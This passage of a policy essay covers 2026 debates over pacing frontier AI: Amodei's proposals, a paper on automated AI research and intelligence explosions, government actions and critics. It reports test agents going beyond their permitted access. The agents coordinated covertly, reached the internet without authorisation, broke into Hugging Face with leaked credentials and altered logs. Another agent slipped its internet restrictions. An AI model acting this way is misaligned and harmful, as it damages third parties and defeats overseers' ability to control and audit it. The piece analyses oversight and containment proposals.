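Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could barely act or deceive. Using a pause to study their alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could now use an extra year or two well, but he did not want companies to halt training.

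Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. That would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would not address the danger Amodei had put first, which arises when a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one.

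### The 22-author paper

On 28 September, 22 researchers published the fullest case for preparing for an intelligence explosion. They include Hinton, Bengio, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that once AI can do expert research at today's running costs, one developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

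They use the exponent r from Forethought's growth model and cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than it does today within about 18 months. In the simple model, with r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 6 months, a tenfold speed-up takes ten doublings, or about 26 months. To reach it in 18 months, the first doubling would have to take about 4 months.

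Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether limited computing power could prevent an intelligence explosion, and they found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, they judge that AI does not yet raise research productivity enough to set off an explosion, but is probably getting close. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported both the warning and the doubts.

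Their proposals follow from these gaps in the evidence. They want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, because nobody can estimate r properly without those figures. Existing reporting laws, they find, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. They also want governments to consider:

- requiring safety measures before a company continues development, or limiting how much capabilities may grow in a given period
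- preparing ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre
- keeping some automated research on isolated networks
- developing methods to verify future agreements between countries
- writing emergency plans for loss of control, international conflict and severe job losses

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary written for the research organisation GovAI, calls the growth limit a "speed limit". It also acknowledges the danger that a government with the power to slow AI research could use it against every company except the one it favours.

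### The attack on Hugging Face

The calls followed a summer of security failures, which could explain them without any belief in an intelligence explosion. In July, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents hacking tests that each was supposed to complete alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were later investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused real harm.

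Proposals from before and after the July attack show what changed:

| | June | August to November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Independent tests of the largest models | Evaluators permanently inside the company, who also examine training |
| Power to stop | Government can block a release | Limits on the pace of progress; ways to pause particular research jobs |
| Incidents | Companies report serious ones promptly | Reports also cover systems used only inside the company |
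| Containment | Strong security to prevent theft of models | Isolated networks to stop models from getting out |

The wish to slow AI development came before the attack, as did the idea of testing models for their ability to automate research. Anthropic says it had begun arranging METR's assessment earlier in the year. Mowshowitz argues that the reasons for the July letter were just as good before anyone heard about the Hugging Face attack. But the later proposals focus much more on what happens inside a company before a release, and the attack is a good explanation for that. The agents were internal, so a rule that only let governments block releases would not have stopped them.

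The speed limit is harder to attribute to the attack. Someone who worried only about agents breaking into computers would want better isolation and monitoring, and might not care how quickly models improved. Amodei connects the two concerns because he thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast depends on continued fast progress, but not on an intelligence explosion.

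The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, and that OpenAI ran reckless experiments because it saw the hacking test as a milestone towards it. In his view, belief in superintelligence helped cause the incident, which then made the belief look more credible. He concedes that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score before selling shares. His evidence about motive comes partly from unnamed people connected to the companies, so it is suggestive at best.

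### What companies and governments did

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work, mostly after incidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused more work after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These decisions were costly, but each company made them without agreeing with competitors on a slower pace.

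The clearest case of a government stopping a model was unrelated to these calls. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports. The order shows that the government could already interrupt the use of a frontier model without the tests and protections against favouritism that Amodei had asked for no more than two weeks earlier.

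President Trump rejected a slowdown. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that at the United Nations in September, Trump proposed calling the technology "super intelligence" and told world leaders that whoever won it "wins". He used the vocabulary of people who fear losing control to argue for a race. The reaction from China was also negative. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes a description of Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook" and reports that the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

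The two governments nevertheless agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. American officials called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them an AI dialogue in its statement. Neither side accepted a limit on development. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use the talks to draw up guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. In the same report, it asks Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America. The two requests are consistent if the aim is to be able to slow down later without giving up a lead now.

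On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still matter, because a company that has publicly accepted an auditor will find it awkward to argue that audits are impossible.

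By November, Amodei wanted Congress to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that he also backed three bills on chip controls. His plan therefore keeps part of the argument for racing, since he, like Aschenbrenner, wants the United States to have a lead large enough to give it time for safety work.

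Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much stronger bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a cabinet-level agency.

Support for a ban became more vocal on 22 November, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the whole industry would probably have to change course. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded with calls to pause development. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang did not commit Meta to slowing down or ask a government to make it do so. This omission matters more than the warning because Wang had more direct control over one frontier developer's research than almost anyone else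 in the debate.

### Jobs, deepfakes and the bargain over state laws

Amodei's own proposals did come to pay less attention to present harms. His June essay covered jobs at length. He suggested insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and perhaps a basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Anthropic published a policy framework on job losses at the same time and promised substantial money to support it. Neither the three steps of September nor the five principles of November deal with employment, though there is no sign that Anthropic withdrew the framework or its funding.

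Other people combined the two concerns. Sanders wanted both a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres, which were already a big issue for voters. Chan and colleagues recommend giving citizens and civil society access to AI that can help them detect and contest harmful uses. They propose this as preparation for much more powerful systems, but it would also help someone challenge an unfair decision made with AI today.

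Bargaining over federal law is a more direct threat to work on present harms. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees that states must stay free to regulate frontier AI, but he sees room for federal rules to override theirs on deepfakes, content labels and child safety, which he regards as ordinary regulatory questions. If legislators took that approach, they could protect frontier oversight by giving up state laws on present harms. Such a trade is the most plausible form of the distraction claim. So far it is only one commentator's view of an acceptable compromise, and both kinds of protection survived the 2025 Senate vote on state AI laws.

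### Who counts as an expert

Critics thought the autumn's debate gave AI companies too much say in defining the problem. Emily Bender, who had replied to the pause letter in 2023, objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", according to Prospect. She thinks journalists treat people in the industry as authorities whether they predict wonders or disaster, and treat everyone else as sceptics to ignore or pigeonhole. Jack Stilgoe of University College London wrote that if governments regulate a "future fantasy", they will "lose sight of where the real power lies" and neglect the technology that already exists.

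Bender's complaint is partly justified for the employees' letter, since people qualified to sign it by working for an AI company. It is less justified for Chan and colleagues, since four of the 22 list affiliations with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and the rest include a philosopher, a legal scholar and several university computer scientists. Knowing how models work is also relevant to judging whether they can automate research, though much less relevant to deciding how much risk the public should accept or who should have the power to stop AI development.

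Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, counts a surge of safety concern about once a year since 2023 and blames the language used to describe AI. Sinha argues that terms such as "hallucination" and "rogue" agents make software seem like a mind with intentions. Such words can lead lawmakers to look for a rebellious machine when they should be examining how a company set up its experiment. But even in Sinha's plainer description, the agents got past the barriers around their test, used leaked passwords and keys to reach Hugging Face's servers, and altered logs. That is a serious security failure and a good reason for the frontier oversight that many of those calling for a slowdown wanted.

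Salvaggio doubts the feedback loop itself. An improvement loop without people needs an automatic signal to replace human judgement, and he argues that current models cannot produce equally good signals for every part of the work. Many copies of one model also tend to converge on the same ideas, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own speaker until only noise is left. His argument applies to a loop without people, but much less to the AI-assisted research that METR found at Anthropic.

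Some critics who don't believe in an intelligence explosion still focus on frontier AI. Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but he wants governments to intervene at OpenAI and Anthropic because he thinks their pursuit of it will cause more cyberattacks. He would accept much of the same oversight as Amodei, for nearly opposite reasons.

### Warnings from a company about to sell shares

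Anthropic reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before its June post, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Salvaggio notes that by mid-November it was aiming for $1.4 trillion. Gary Marcus concluded in June that the company was promoting the listing and talking about "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business. In the same report, David Sacks complained that Anthropic issued warnings, raced ahead anyway, and then asked the government to save people from it.

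The suspicion is reasonable because a company that warns its product can almost build its own successor is also telling investors that it may soon have something enormously valuable. A coordinated slowdown would also suit whoever is ahead. Amodei wrote that pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the political scientist Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead at the time. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. That objection holds even if Amodei is completely sincere.

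In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a test of Anthropic's sincerity, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. He said the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, but let everyone else do so. He claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. It probably wouldn't, because a rival could use the best model to overtake its maker, and the next leader would face the same choice. But Anthropic could make this real sacrifice without waiting for anyone else, and it has not done so.

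Some of the people giving warnings had little to gain from a share sale. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, according to NDTV. Hinton had left Google three years earlier and had been warning about AI since then. The anonymous signatories of the July letter got no publicity from it, and their anonymity suggests some of them feared consequences at work. Anthropic was also concerned about automated research before its listing, and set thresholds for it in 2024. Some of its proposals, including a legal power to block its releases, would cost it money.

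The charge is more convincing for June than for September. The June post came days after the filing and committed Anthropic to nothing. By September there had been an attack that nobody had planned as publicity, and Anthropic offered outsiders access to its training. Even so, Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic and xAI were still seeking or raising money to build more capable systems while their leaders endorsed pacing. Self-interest can explain why Amodei wanted everyone to slow down together instead of going first, but so can the racing argument, which he seems to hold sincerely. Either would lead Anthropic to keep training while it waited for the others.
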